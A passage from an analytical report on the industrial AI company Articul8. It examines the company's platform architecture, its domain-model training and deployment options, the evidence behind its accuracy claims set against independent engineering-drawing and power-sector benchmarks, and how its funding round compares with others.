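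Articul8 demonstrated this at AI Field Day 7, an event where technology companies present their products. According to Tech Field Day, the organiser, the software turned a 200,000-page aerospace dataset into a graph of more than 6 million entities without manual labelling. ZenML's *Domain-Specific AI Platform for Manufacturing and Supply Chain Optimization* (2025), a summary of a talk by Articul8 and AWS, gives almost the same totals for about 50,000 documents from one customer, so both accounts probably describe the same dataset. Neither gives an error rate. If 99% of the entities were correct, about 60,000 would be wrong. Users can correct mistakes, and Tech Field Day says the software tracks changes to the graph.

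Articul8 also says that Data Perception builds the graph "without requiring data movement". Townsend (2026), in *Articul8 AI Platform*, an assessment for technology buyers, explains that the original files stay in the customer's databases while Articul8 builds a separate layer of meaning on top. The software still has to read the files and store what it learns from them. The graph therefore contains confidential information too, and needs as much protection as the originals. (Townsend's firm, The CTO Advisor, marks the assessment as involving a commercial relationship, so it is not fully independent.)

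*ModelMesh* selects the models and tools to answer the engineer's question. Subramaniyan told Emerj that the choice depends on the question, the available data and the context, and that ModelMesh sometimes splits a complex question into smaller ones. For the pump, one smaller question might be whether vibration rose before each failure, which an ordinary statistical program could answer. Another might be whether the last repair followed the manual. Subramaniyan told VentureBeat that general-purpose models often struggle with that kind of question because a manual can contain thousands of steps that only make sense in order.

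ModelMesh then combines the partial answers. According to ZenML, an internal service called LLM-IQ continually scores the available models, which include some from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. So Articul8 objects only to using general-purpose models alone, and some of the good answers its customers get may come partly from those models.

*AgentMesh* coordinates AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. One agent might search a pump's repair history while another compares sensor readings and a third checks a proposed fix against safety rules.

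It is unclear whether AgentMesh is a new layer or mostly a new name for ModelMesh. At the 2025 Paris Air Show, Articul8 demonstrated agents that found a mismatch between an aircraft's nose cone and its radome, the cover that protects the radar, then adjusted the shape in a 3D modelling program and wrote a compliance note for the supplier. New Equipment Digest's *Multi-Agent GenAI Platform Streamlines Aerospace Engineering Challenges* credits ModelMesh with coordinating the agents. Articul8's June 2026 release attributes this coordination to AgentMesh and doesn't mention ModelMesh. A month later, the ASME announcement called ModelMesh the company's "autonomous reasoning engine" and didn't mention AgentMesh.

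Townsend reports that Articul8 claims to keep an audit trail of every decision, including how the software split up the engineer's question and which agents it used. The engineer could see, for instance, that the answer relied on a vibration reading from March and a particular work order. That makes the answer quicker to check, but the agents could still misidentify the faulty part even if the records they cite are genuine.

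Articul8 claims repeatability as one of its strengths but has not explained how it combines this with flexible model selection. If LLM-IQ's scores change, the same question could go to a different model next month and get a different answer. A customer could probably prevent this by fixing the model versions, but would then miss improvements.

### How Articul8 makes a domain-specific model

In April 2026, AWS described how Articul8 adapts Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta had trained Maverick to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and other material, which gave it general language ability and knowledge.

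The first stage is *continued pre-training*. Articul8 trains the model again to predict what comes next in a text, this time using thousands of technical and scientific documents about subjects like transformers and turbines. This adjusts the model's parameters to fit the vocabulary and facts of the field.

The next step is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example questions paired with good answers. A model that has only been pre-trained might continue a question about a pump with more questions, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead.

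In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from people, another model or an automatic test, such as checking whether code runs. Articul8 alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning until it is satisfied with the result.

Many companies skip this training and use retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to a general-purpose model along with the question. VMware (2026), which sells software for private clouds, argues that training lets a model learn how the ideas in a field relate, so that it depends less on retrieving the right document. But new facts require more training, and a fact stored in a model's parameters is hard to trace to a source. Articul8 uses both methods. The pump's repair history changes every week, so it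 belongs in the knowledge graph, while general knowledge of why pumps fail can go into the model.

AWS's published account leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the training, including how much text Articul8 used, who wrote the example answers and how the reinforcement learning scored answers. Other companies have disclosed more. For example, the AI Alliance's account of Llamarine, a maritime model that the AI company Aitomatic built with Furuno, gives the base model (Llama 3.1 70B), the two training stages and the hardware (eight Nvidia A100 chips).

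Articul8 has been more open about its computing. *Accelerating Articul8's domain-specific model development with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (Nascimento, Viana and Von Zuben, 2025) reported that the company kept its training machines busy more than 95% of the time. In one test with an older model, Llama 2 13B, four times as much hardware made training 3.8 times as fast. According to ZenML, Articul8 produces a new domain-specific model about every two weeks. These figures suggest that Articul8 trains models efficiently, but they don't show whether the models are good.

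### Dependence on Meta

Articul8 builds on Maverick, a model that handles both text and images. Felipe Viana, Articul8's head of applied research, told AWS that the company previously had to coordinate separate models for the two.

The unmodified Maverick model also scored 80% on multiple-choice questions about electric power, according to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), slides from a nonprofit research institute for the power industry. Some of the expertise in Articul8's energy model therefore probably came from Meta.

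Competitors can download Maverick too. What they can't easily copy is Articul8's training data, its methods and the software around the model.

Articul8 can keep running the copies it has already trained even if Meta never releases another open-weight model, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. Maverick came out in April 2025, a year before AWS published its account. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a listing from Concentrate AI, which resells access to models, marks it as "deprecating" on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting ready-made models. This is a sign that Maverick is ageing, though it should not affect the versions Articul8 trains and runs itself.

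To switch to another base model, Articul8 would have to repeat its training and testing. It has some experience with this, since it worked with Llama 2 before Llama 4. It has also tied itself more closely to AWS and to Meta, Llama's developer, by joining an AWS programme for startups that build with Llama, which it announced in November 2025 (Articul8, 2025).

### Where the software runs

Customers can choose how far the software is from the outside world:

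- Articul8 can host it for them.
- It can run in a virtual private cloud, a section of a cloud provider's network that the customer controls.
- It can run on the customer's own machines, with or without an outside connection. Machines with no connection to outside networks are *air-gapped*.

Since the BCG project, Articul8's pitch has included keeping data inside the customer's own systems. A chipmaker's production settings are valuable trade secrets, and a utility's network drawings could help someone plan an attack on the grid. EPRI Journal suggests that utilities consider running open-weight models in-house for sensitive work. It also advises them to test the models on power-sector questions first and have engineers review any output that affects safety or reliability.

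An air gap protects data well but limits which models the software can use. Air-gapped machines can't send a question to OpenAI or Anthropic over the internet, so the software relies more on open-weight models and Articul8's own. The air-gapped version is also likely to lag behind the hosted one, because someone has to carry in each update and test it.

The customer also needs enough hardware. According to Townsend, Articul8 does not supply computers, networks, or the software that shares AI chips among different jobs. A customer that uses its own machines has to arrange all of these, but Articul8 handles them in the hosted version.

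AWS wrote that Articul8's models have a "compact parameter count" and suit customers with strict hardware budgets. This is surprising, because Maverick has about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a design described in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), and uses only 17 billion of those parameters for each piece of text. This makes it fast for its size, but the machine normally keeps all 400 billion in memory. At one byte each, they take up 400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the customer needs at least five chips and would probably buy a server with eight, which typically costs several hundred thousand dollars.

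Articul8 may have made its finished models much smaller, or AWS may have meant only the 17 billion active parameters. A buyer should find out which is true before setting a budget.

Running the software also takes skilled staff. The platform uses Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and ZenML counts more than 50 AWS services in Articul8's standard design for AWS. A factory that runs the platform on its own machines would need substitutes for those it uses. Articul8 creates new models every two weeks, but customers do not have to retrain theirs that often. ZenML seems to have misread the two-week figure, as it worries that retraining at that pace would be too much work for some organisations.

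Townsend found that Articul8 had moved its main training work from Intel chips to Nvidia's, and saw no evidence that the platform supports AMD's MI300X chip. The move to Nvidia was a setback for Intel if, as Futurum suggested, Intel spun the company out partly to increase demand for its own hardware.

Leaving Articul8 could also be expensive. Townsend counts 21 components of the platform and concludes that Articul8 controls all of them. A customer who leaves keeps the original files but may have to rebuild the knowledge graph and the agents with another supplier. Customers choose this kind of software partly to stay in control, so before signing, they would benefit from negotiating the right to export the graph.

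### Deployments in use

Intel's factory assistant is the best-known deployment. It combines sensor readings, production settings and defect records from separate systems, and Townsend reports that this cut investigations from days to hours. Articul8 claims savings in the millions in the full title of a case study, *How Intel leveraged Articul8's platform to build a GenAI-powered root cause analysis*.

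Intel does not appear to have published its own account of the benefits. In a white paper, Intel (2025) described a different platform, One AI, which its IT department built with open-source tools to replace scattered chatbots. One AI's agents choose the best language model for each task, much as ModelMesh does. This suggests that a large company with good engineers can build some of what Articul8 sells, though Intel may use the two systems for different jobs.

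ZenML gives a more detailed example from an unnamed European carmaker that produces about 1,300 cars a day. Two experts, with 40 and 30 years of experience, reviewed production problems from 6 to 8 every morning, and both were close to retirement. Articul8 built a graph from more than 300,000 past incidents and linked it to suppliers, contracts, procedures and stock levels. The time to send an incident to the right people fell from 90 seconds to 30.

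The saving in time is modest. If the two experts worked separately and spent 90 seconds on each incident, they could handle 160 in a morning, for a combined four hours of work. At 30 seconds each, the same incidents would take 80 minutes. Keeping the experts' knowledge after they retire could be worth much more, especially if it helps the factory find the causes of defects, but ZenML gives no measurement of that. The account also comes from Articul8 and AWS, not the carmaker.

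In January 2026 Articul8 (2026) announced a successful deployment at "a leading semiconductor company based in Santa Clara". The deployment runs on Google Cloud, works with Google's AI models, and supports product development and sales. Townsend treats this customer as separate from Intel, but Intel, Nvidia and AMD are all headquartered in Santa Clara, so the description alone does not rule Intel out.

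At BCG, Townsend reports a 39% increase in completed work and a 27% improvement in the relevance of search results. It is unclear how these figures were measured. He also lists a financial research system that covers 2 million documents. He does not name the customer, though Franklin Templeton would be a plausible candidate.

### Partnerships still in development

EPRI launched the Open Power AI Consortium in March 2025 to develop and share AI for the power industry. By June 2026 it had more than 250 members, over 130 of them technology providers, according to Bolo AI (2026), which had just joined. Members are not necessarily Articul8 customers, and EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium* page lists possible competitors such as Palantir alongside Articul8.

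Articul8 has a larger role than most members because it is using EPRI's private technical library to develop models with EPRI and Nvidia. Nvidia said at the launch that the first version had used hundreds of H100 chips and would soon be available for early access. Jeremy Renshaw, who leads EPRI's AI work, told POWER that a general model might misunderstand terms such as "black start" (restarting a power system after a complete shutdown). At that point the partners had not released the model publicly.

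The consortium's energy model may still be unreleased. EPRI's undated page *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* tells readers to "stay tuned" for it and describes trials with utilities as the next phase. The page could be out of date, and some members may have had private access, but there is no public account of a utility using the model in its daily work.

Articul8 sells a model called A8-Energy, which Townsend says the company developed with EPRI. It is unclear how A8-Energy relates to the consortium's model. The first version of the consortium's model existed before Meta released Maverick, so it can't be the Maverick-based energy model that AWS described a year later. Nvidia also called the consortium's model "open", whereas A8-Energy is proprietary. Utilities that expected a model they could download and modify may have to license one instead.

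The ASME model was also unfinished when the partners announced it on 14 July 2026. ASME publishes about 600 codes and standards, including the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which engineers around the world use to design equipment that won't burst. ASME wrote in the announcement that the model "transforms" how engineers use these documents, but also that the partners "are developing" it. They gave no release date or price.

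Engineers will be able to ask the model questions directly. Companies will also be able to connect the standards to their own design software and AI agents, in the cloud or on their own machines. ASME reported "early validation" from several large companies but didn't name them or describe any tests. Khayrullina (2026), in *The ASME–Articul8 Partnership*, sees the project as a test of whether a standards publisher can turn trusted documents into a valuable AI product. The project also gives Articul8 a chance to work with material that competitors can't freely use.

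In Japan, Itochu Techno-Solutions agreed in January 2026 to resell Articul8's software. The reseller could introduce Articul8 to customers that an American startup would struggle to reach. But the agreement doesn't show that any Japanese factory is using the software, because a reseller can sign before it has found buyers.

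## Are Articul8's specialised models more accurate than general-purpose ones?

Articul8's models probably beat small general-purpose models on questions from their own fields. No published outside test shows that they beat the best general-purpose models, and the company's own evidence that they do is hard to interpret. Its best-known figure, 96.9% accuracy, first appeared in a comparison with a small open-weight model and appeared again seven months later beside a score for GPT-5.

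### Where the 96.9% comes from

In November 2025, Subramaniyan told Chowdhry that A8-Energy was 96.9% accurate across ten regulatory and infrastructure topics, compared with 71.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. OpenAI released it in the same week as GPT-5, which is much more capable.

Articul8 used the same score in both of its 2026 funding releases, but it changed how it described the rival and then the test.

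| Date | Test, as Articul8 described it | Articul8's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Ten regulatory and infrastructure topics | 96.9% | 71.3% (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| January 2026 | Regulatory and infrastructure topics | 96.9% | 71.3% ("general-purpose alternatives") |
| June 2026 | Industrial entity extraction | 96.9% | 71% (GPT-5) |

In January, Articul8 didn't name the rival, GPT-OSS-20B. It is a general-purpose model, so the wording was defensible, but many readers would have pictured something closer to ChatGPT. In June, Articul8 named GPT-5 and added scores of 62% for Llama 4 Scout and 58% for Llama 3.3 70B, two open-weight models from Meta. The task had changed to *entity extraction*, which means picking out the things a text mentions. From a report on the refinery pump, for example, a model might have to extract the serial number, the failed bearing and the date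 of the repair.

As described, the November and June figures can't be the same result, because the tasks and rivals differ. But the numbers are almost identical, which would be an unlikely coincidence for two separate tests. If Articul8's score were equally likely to fall anywhere from 90% to 99.9%, and the rival's anywhere from 60% to 79%, the chance of both matching would be about 1 in 2,000.

Articul8 seems more likely to have reused the 2025 result in June and labelled it wrongly. Both descriptions could also be accurate if the test asked models to pull rules and equipment names out of regulatory documents and GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-OSS-20B, but that would mean GPT-5 did no better than a far smaller model. Until Articul8 explains the match, the November version is the safest to quote because it is the earliest first-hand account and names a specific rival for a specific set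 of topics.

The test may date from August 2025. *Domain-Specific GPTs vs Industry Benchmarks* (Youssef, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI prompts, cites Articul8 benchmarks from that month and gives voltage stability as an example of the energy topics. Articul8 does not appear to have published the questions. It does not say in any of its three announcements how many there were, who wrote them, how the answers were marked, or whether similar questions were in the model's training data. A gap of 26 percentage points is too large to be due to chance unless the test was very short, so A8-Energy probably did beat GPT-OSS-20B, but how much that matters depends on the questions.

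Two of the company's broader claims go further than its results. In June it called the accuracy gap between specialised and general-purpose AI "substantial and widening", but the published gap had barely changed, from 25.6 points in November to about 26 in June. By then GPT-5 was ten months old and OpenAI had released several successors. Subramaniyan also told Chowdhry that the models, combined with a customer's own data, outperform general ones "by orders of magnitude in accuracy". Even a tenfold gain in accuracy is impossible over a rival that already gets 71% right. A8-Energy was wrong 3.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 28.7%, so A8-Energy made about a ninth as many errors, a difference of close to one order of magnitude.

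### Articul8's other test scores

The other results Youssef collected are more mixed, which makes them rather more believable. On FinQA, a public set of questions about company financial reports, Articul8's 8-billion-parameter finance model scored 80.6%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. On a second finance test, the gap was only one point. Articul8's model for turning plain questions into database queries scored 73%, about 11 points ahead of the two OpenAI models.

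Articul8's results are mixed for Verilog, a language engineers use to design chips. About 89% of the code from its 8-billion-parameter model compiled, meaning it followed the rules of the language, compared with 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. But only 54% of the Articul8 model's code passed tests of whether the design worked, compared with 56% for GPT-OSS-20B. The extra training taught the small model to write valid Verilog but did not improve its designs. A larger version, with 70 billion parameters, did better, passing 61% of the tests.

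Articul8 has made bolder comparisons in chip design. A year after the spinout, it claimed that its chip model was twice as good as the best open-source models and at least matched GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Fierce Electronics' *Speak AI clearly*. Both rival models are now several generations old.

In April 2026 AWS reported that Articul8's energy model, by then built on Llama 4 Maverick, was 88% accurate overall on the company's own energy benchmarks. That 12% error rate is nearly four times the 3.1% in the earlier, better-known claim. The newer test may be broader or harder, in which case 88% is the better guide to the accuracy a customer would see.

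AWS's headline, however, described this as detecting equipment failures with 88% accuracy. The article itself attributes the number to energy benchmarks with results by topic, which sound like tests of knowledge about energy. A model that can explain why transformers overheat may not be able to detect that a particular one is about to. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If a pump fails on one day in a hundred, a program that predicts "no failure" every day is 99% accurate but never catches a failure.

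The unmodified Maverick scored 80% on EPRI's multiple-choice questions. If the questions on which Articul8's model scored 88% are about as hard, Articul8's training added roughly eight points. That would be a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the 26-point gap in the press releases.

### What 70% precision and 78% recall mean

Articul8's other June result concerns single-line diagrams, which are simplified maps of electrical systems. Symbols stand for transformers, switches and motors, and a single line represents a whole set of wires. Articul8 said its software found components in these diagrams with 70% precision and 78% recall, and that general-purpose models scored below 1% on both.

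*Recall* is the share of the real components that the software finds. *Precision* is the share of the components it reports that are real:

- recall = correct finds ÷ all real components
- precision = correct finds ÷ everything reported

Suppose a drawing has 100 components. At 78% recall, the software finds 78 and misses 22. At 70% precision, those 78 are 70% of everything it reports, so it reports about 111 components, of which about 33 are wrong. Some of the wrong ones may be symbols that aren't in the drawing, and others may be real symbols with the wrong label.

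Neither number means much alone, because software that marked every spot on the page as a transformer would find all the transformers, giving it perfect recall but very low precision. Researchers often combine the two in an *F1 score*, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Articul8's F1 score is about 74%.

Articul8 called this "production-quality", which is reasonable if an engineer checks every drawing and would otherwise type out the list by hand. The engineer would have to remove 33 wrong entries and add 22 missing ones. The missing ones take longer because the engineer has to search the whole drawing again to find them. 70% precision would be far too low for automated tasks, such as ordering spare parts or deciding which switch isolates a transformer before someone works on it.

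The general models' scores below 1% look strange, since such models can usually recognise a motor symbol when shown one. The way Articul8 scored the test probably explains this. In tests of this kind, software often has to draw a box around each symbol, and the box counts only if it overlaps the true position closely enough. General models are often bad at giving coordinates. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports that boxes from two small open-weight models overlapped the true ones by less than 0.1% on average, although the same models counted the symbols correctly about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an average overlap of 42.5%.

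So Articul8's figure could be accurate and still be weak evidence of whether general models understand the drawings. It would also depend heavily on which models the company tried, and Articul8 did not name them.

### A fairer rival for reading drawings

Engineers can also find symbols on drawings with a small program trained only for that task. In *ESC-YOLOv8*, Bhanbhro, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built one for single-line diagrams by modifying YOLOv8, a widely used program that detects objects in images. They labelled 17,085 symbols of nine types, including motors, switches and voltmeters. Their detector reached 96.5% recall and an F1 of 95.6%, which implies a precision of about 95%. At those rates, it would find 96 or 97 of the 100 components on a drawing and make about five false detections.

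The researchers' modified YOLOv8 has only 9 million parameters and processes an image in about a hundredth of a second on a high-end gaming graphics card. Even the standard YOLOv8 had an F1 of about 90%.

The comparison with Articul8 is still imperfect, because the drawings were different and the detector had to recognise only nine types of symbol. It may also have been tested on near-copies of its training images, because the researchers made altered copies of their images, for example by flipping them, apparently before dividing the images into training and test sets. On a second collection of 1,200 images from a university in Pakistan, the detector got an F1 of 92.8%, but the researchers used 80% of that collection for training too. Neither result shows how the detector would do on a drawing style it had never seen.

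That is a serious weakness in practice. *Zero-Shot Detection and Classification of Symbols in P&IDs* (Odqvist, 2026), a thesis on diagrams of pipes and instruments, points out that symbols vary from project to project and that labelled drawings from real projects are scarce. A company might have to label thousands of symbols before a detector worked on its archive. Articul8 has not said whether its software reached 70% and 78% on unfamiliar drawings with dozens of symbol types or on drawings similar to those it had trained on. The result is weak in the second case, but in the first it is much better than it looks beside Bhanbhro and colleagues' scores.

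General-purpose models also do far better when engineers build some software around them. In April 2026 a Microsoft employee described a system that extracts parts lists from single-line diagrams using GPT-5.4 and a Microsoft program for reading text in images. *Extracting BOMs from Electrical Drawings with AI* (jihyeseo, 2026) explains that the model did badly when given a whole page, missing components, inventing others and assigning some to the wrong cabinet. When the system instead split each page into panels and handled them one at a time, it got 277 of 294 parts right, or 94%.

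This test covered only four pages and 53 panels, and Microsoft sells both products. An expert's corrections to earlier errors raised the score from 89% to 94%, so the final instructions may suit those four pages unusually well. The system listed 346 items. If the other 69 were mistakes, its precision was about 80%. It needed about an hour even after someone had supplied the cropped panels.

Even so, software took the result from a failed whole-page attempt to 94%, with no special training of the model. *Enhancing OCR-based Engineering Diagram Analysis by Integrating Diverse External Legends with VLMs*, by Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova and Bosch, a team from the engineering company McDermott and three universities, describes a similar approach. Their system combined text-reading software with a general model that could read each diagram's symbol key, and it listed instruments with 99.7% precision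 and 95.9% recall. Instruments usually have printed labels, which makes them easier to find than bare symbols, but this accuracy is much closer to what a plant would need. Articul8 compared its complete platform with unaided general models, the form in which a competent engineering team would be least likely to use them.

### What EPRI found, and what it has not tested

The best independent test of power-sector knowledge comes from EPRI, a research institute that is also one of Articul8's partners. Its 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, according to the American Public Power Association, and EPRI used them to test models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered multiple-choice questions, first without web search and then with it, and also gave short answers in their own words. Each model took the test several times so that EPRI could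 report how much its scores varied, according to EPRI Journal.

EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that leading models scored 83–86% on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy fell by about 27 points when they had to write their own answers, and the top models scored only 46–71% on the hardest questions. Web search improved accuracy by just 2–4% and sometimes misled the models.

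The drop is a good reason to ask what kind of questions an accuracy claim is based on. If each question has four options, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 85%. The options can also remind a model of an answer it would not have produced on its own. When an engineer asks why a pump keeps failing, the model has no options to choose from. Articul8 has not said whether its 96.9% or its 88% came from multiple-choice questions.

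EPRI's results also suggest that GPT-OSS-20B was a weak baseline. Leading general models scored 83–86% on power-sector multiple-choice questions, and the best open-weight ones scored about 81%. EPRI and Articul8 used different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a utility choosing software in late 2025 could have used one of those stronger models, and A8-Energy's lead over them was probably much smaller than 26 points.

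EPRI does not appear to have published a score for any of Articul8's models. It has been developing a domain-specific model, the "Energy DSM", with Articul8 and Nvidia, and still lists comparing it with general models as a future step. That comparison is the most useful missing result, since EPRI already has the questions, the scoring system and access to the model.

Even that comparison would need care, because EPRI helped develop the model and so has an interest in a good score. EPRI's experts also drew the questions from public sources that include its own reports, and the energy model is trained on EPRI's library. The training data may therefore include documents that contain the answers. A utility that mainly wants to search EPRI's research would benefit from this. On other questions about the grid, the score would overstate the model's accuracy unless EPRI kept some reports out of the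 training.

### How newer general models do on engineering drawings

Articul8's published comparisons include no general-purpose model newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Outside researchers have tested several later models on technical drawings. Their results support Articul8's view that drawings are hard for general models, but not its claim that such models are practically unusable.

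In an earlier test of older models, the McDermott researchers and two colleagues showed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models an example of a symbol and asked them to find it on an engineering blueprint (Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova et al., 2025, *BlueprintSymVL*). An answer was correct only if it gave both the right number of symbols and the right labels. The models did worse on crowded drawings, confused similar symbols and sometimes reported symbols that weren't there. The researchers concluded that such models should not read blueprints without a person checking.

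In June 2026, the month of Articul8's release, *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) reported how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models could list every numbered part in 494 diagrams from US military repair manuals. The models found between 61% and 87% of the parts, whereas an ordinary text-reading program found about 1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61% to 82% when told to work step by step.

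These scores are roughly level with Articul8's 78% recall, but the models got credit for listing part numbers, which made the task easier. Most of the diagrams show a machine pulled apart, with a number beside each part. Kumar and colleagues did not measure precision on this task, so a model could gain by guessing that a drawing with parts 1 to 20 also had a part 21. The models were much worse at naming the parts in the manual's terms, though some of the errors were only differences in wording, such as writing "self-locking nut" where the manual puts the noun first. On 60 questions that an expert wrote about 12 of the diagrams, the models' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

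In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested even newer models on 1,574 counting questions about circuit diagrams, floor plans, mechanical drawings and molecules, such as how many capacitors a circuit contains. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact number 59% of the time, GPT-5.6 54% and Claude Opus 5 52%. GPT-5.6 did best on the questions about circuits and simple floor plans, with 57%. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for the Google and Anthropic models and set it to medium for GPT-5.6, so these may not be the models' best scores.

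They also trained their own specialised model, starting from a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model and rewarding it for correct counts and correctly placed boxes. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 54%, matching GPT-5.6 and beating an open-weight model about 60 times its size, but still trailing Gemini. On circuits and simple floor plans, it improved from 33% to 47%, ten points behind GPT-5.6.

In another test, a specialised model beat GPT-5.6 on diagrams like those it was trained on, but general-purpose models did better on real ones. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 19,200 diagrams of six kinds, including circuits and computer networks, and trained small models to work out what connects to what. On new diagrams from the same generator, their best model had an F1 of 91.6%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.6 and 46.1% for the same small model without the special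 training. On 162 real diagrams from an outside collection, Claude Opus 5 led on one type, with 81% against 73% for the better of the two specialised models, and GPT-5.6 led on the other, with 69% against 56%.

A small model with the right training can beat a top general one on the kind of drawing it trained on, but lose to it when the drawing style changes. A utility that has drawn its substations the same way for forty years might therefore gain a lot from specialised training, while an engineering contractor that gets drawings from hundreds of clients would probably be better off with the general model.

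By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had stronger models than the ones in these tests. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between those newer models and anything from Articul8.

### Specialised models in other fields

Studies from other fields make Articul8's basic idea quite plausible, since extra training on a subject usually makes a small model better at it. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered energy questions better after further training on energy texts. Comparing a model with its own original version is the easiest test to pass, because it leaves out larger models.

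Some specialised models have matched much larger ones. *Achieving GPT-4o level performance in astronomy* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 80.9% on astronomy questions, about the same as GPT-4o. A military model built on GPT-OSS-20B, the same small model that lost to A8-Energy, equalled or beat GPT-5 on most tests for soldiers and medics, and its scores on general tests barely fell. These results make it easier to believe that Articul8 could match GPT-5 in energy, but the military model's developers wrote the soldier and medic tests themselves.

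Specialised models can also be much cheaper. Cambridge Judge Business School reported that a small model for sorting financial regulations was 38% more accurate, in relative terms, than Gemini 2.5 Pro on money-laundering rules, at one-eightieth of the cost. Gemini can't have scored more than about 72%, because a 38% gain on anything higher would exceed 100%. The small model's developer, RegGenome, has links to the research project that ran the study.

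Several of these results compare a specialised model with a general one that its maker has since replaced. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, discusses a Financial Times article on this problem. Models for whole professions such as law or medicine have often soon fallen behind the next generation of general models. The article suggests that training on one company's own material may give a longer-lasting advantage. That would favour Articul8's work with each customer's records over its ready-made models for energy or finance.

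### When a specialised model is worth buying

The best argument for Articul8 is private data. Even much better successors to GPT-5 can't have learned a refinery's pump repair history if that history has never left the refinery. The same is true to some extent of the EPRI library and ASME's engineering standards, although ASME has published no accuracy figures for the model it is building with Articul8.

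Retrieval can give a general model the same private documents without training, and the main dispute is whether that works as well. C3 AI, which also sells AI to industrial companies, tested the alternatives on writing code for its own platform. General models got 11% of the tasks right when they could search the documentation only once. Letting them use tools and search repeatedly raised this to about 60%, but each answer took about two minutes. C3 AI's own 27-billion-parameter model, trained on the platform, got 74% right and took under a second per answer.

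The company was testing its own model on its own product, so the exact scores deserve some scepticism. But the result fits the EPRI finding that search alone adds little. Tools also closed most of the gap without any training. A general model allowed three more lookups may be good enough for an engineer who can wait two minutes, but it would be too slow to check thousands of sensor alarms an hour.

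Cost matters most for that kind of repetitive work. If sorting a document cost 8 cents with a general model and a tenth of a cent with a specialised one, sorting a million would cost $80,000 with the first and $1,000 with the second. That is the same 80-fold difference as in the Cambridge study. Articul8's saving is probably smaller. Its finance and Verilog models have 8 billion parameters, but its current energy model started from the far larger Maverick.

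Kumar and colleagues warn that providers can change the general-purpose models they host without notice, so a system that passed a utility's checks in March might behave differently in April. A model on the utility's own machines changes only when the utility changes it. But Articul8 has published no measurements of how consistent its answers are, though it says consistency helped it win the June partner.

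A utility with enough hardware can also keep its model in-house without Articul8, by downloading an open-weight general model. On EPRI's multiple-choice questions, the best of these scored only two to five points below the leading closed models. Secrecy is therefore a reason to use an open-weight model, and Articul8 still has to show that its training and software add enough to justify the price.

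General models have improved quickly, but Articul8 can benefit from that too. It can train a newer open-weight model, and its platform already sends some questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can therefore use both specialised and general models through Articul8, and they need to know how much better its whole platform is than the latest general model with the same documents and similar tools.

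A customer could test this fairly cheaply. A refinery might collect 200 past equipment failures whose causes it now knows, keep them out of any training, and give both systems the records from before each diagnosis. Engineers would then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If one system got 80% right and the other 70%, 200 cases would be about enough to rule out luck. Asking each question several times would also show whether each system answers consistently.

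## How does the round compare with other investment in industrial AI?

Articul8's Series B of about $70 million is close in size to two others from spring 2026. JuliaHub, whose software lets engineers simulate machines such as heat pumps and satellites before building them, raised $65 million (Chowdhry, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a $50 million Series B for Orbital Industries, which uses AI to design materials and is starting with products for data centres.

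Other rounds were much smaller or much larger. Arrakis, a seven-month-old company in London and Paris, builds AI for the day-to-day operations of industrial firms. It had raised about $38 million in total by July, according to Kahn's *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work* (2026). PhysicsX (2026), a London company whose models help engineers design hardware, announced $300 million. Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos runs with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, raised $12 billion, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026).

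| Company | Stage | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Series A | $30 million, after a $7.5 million seed round | $140 million post-money |
| Orbital Industries | Series B | $50 million | Unknown |
| JuliaHub | Series B | $65 million | Unknown |
| Articul8 | Series B | About $70 million | About $570 million post-money |
| PhysicsX | Series C | $300 million | About $2.4 billion |
| Prometheus | Series B | $12 billion | $41 billion |

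Articul8 got a better price than Arrakis in one sense, because it sold about 12% of itself for $70 million while Arrakis sold about 21% for $30 million. But Arrakis had only five customers and about 15 staff, so its investors valued it at $28 million per customer. Articul8, which had 29 customers in January, was valued at about $20 million per customer. The comparison is imprecise because customers differ in size, but it suggests that Articul8's valuation was not unusually high for the field.

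PhysicsX has done better than Articul8. Its valuation has more than doubled to $2.4 billion, from almost $1 billion in its previous round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing* (2026). Its named industrial backers include Siemens and the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, while Articul8's most important industrial backer is still anonymous.

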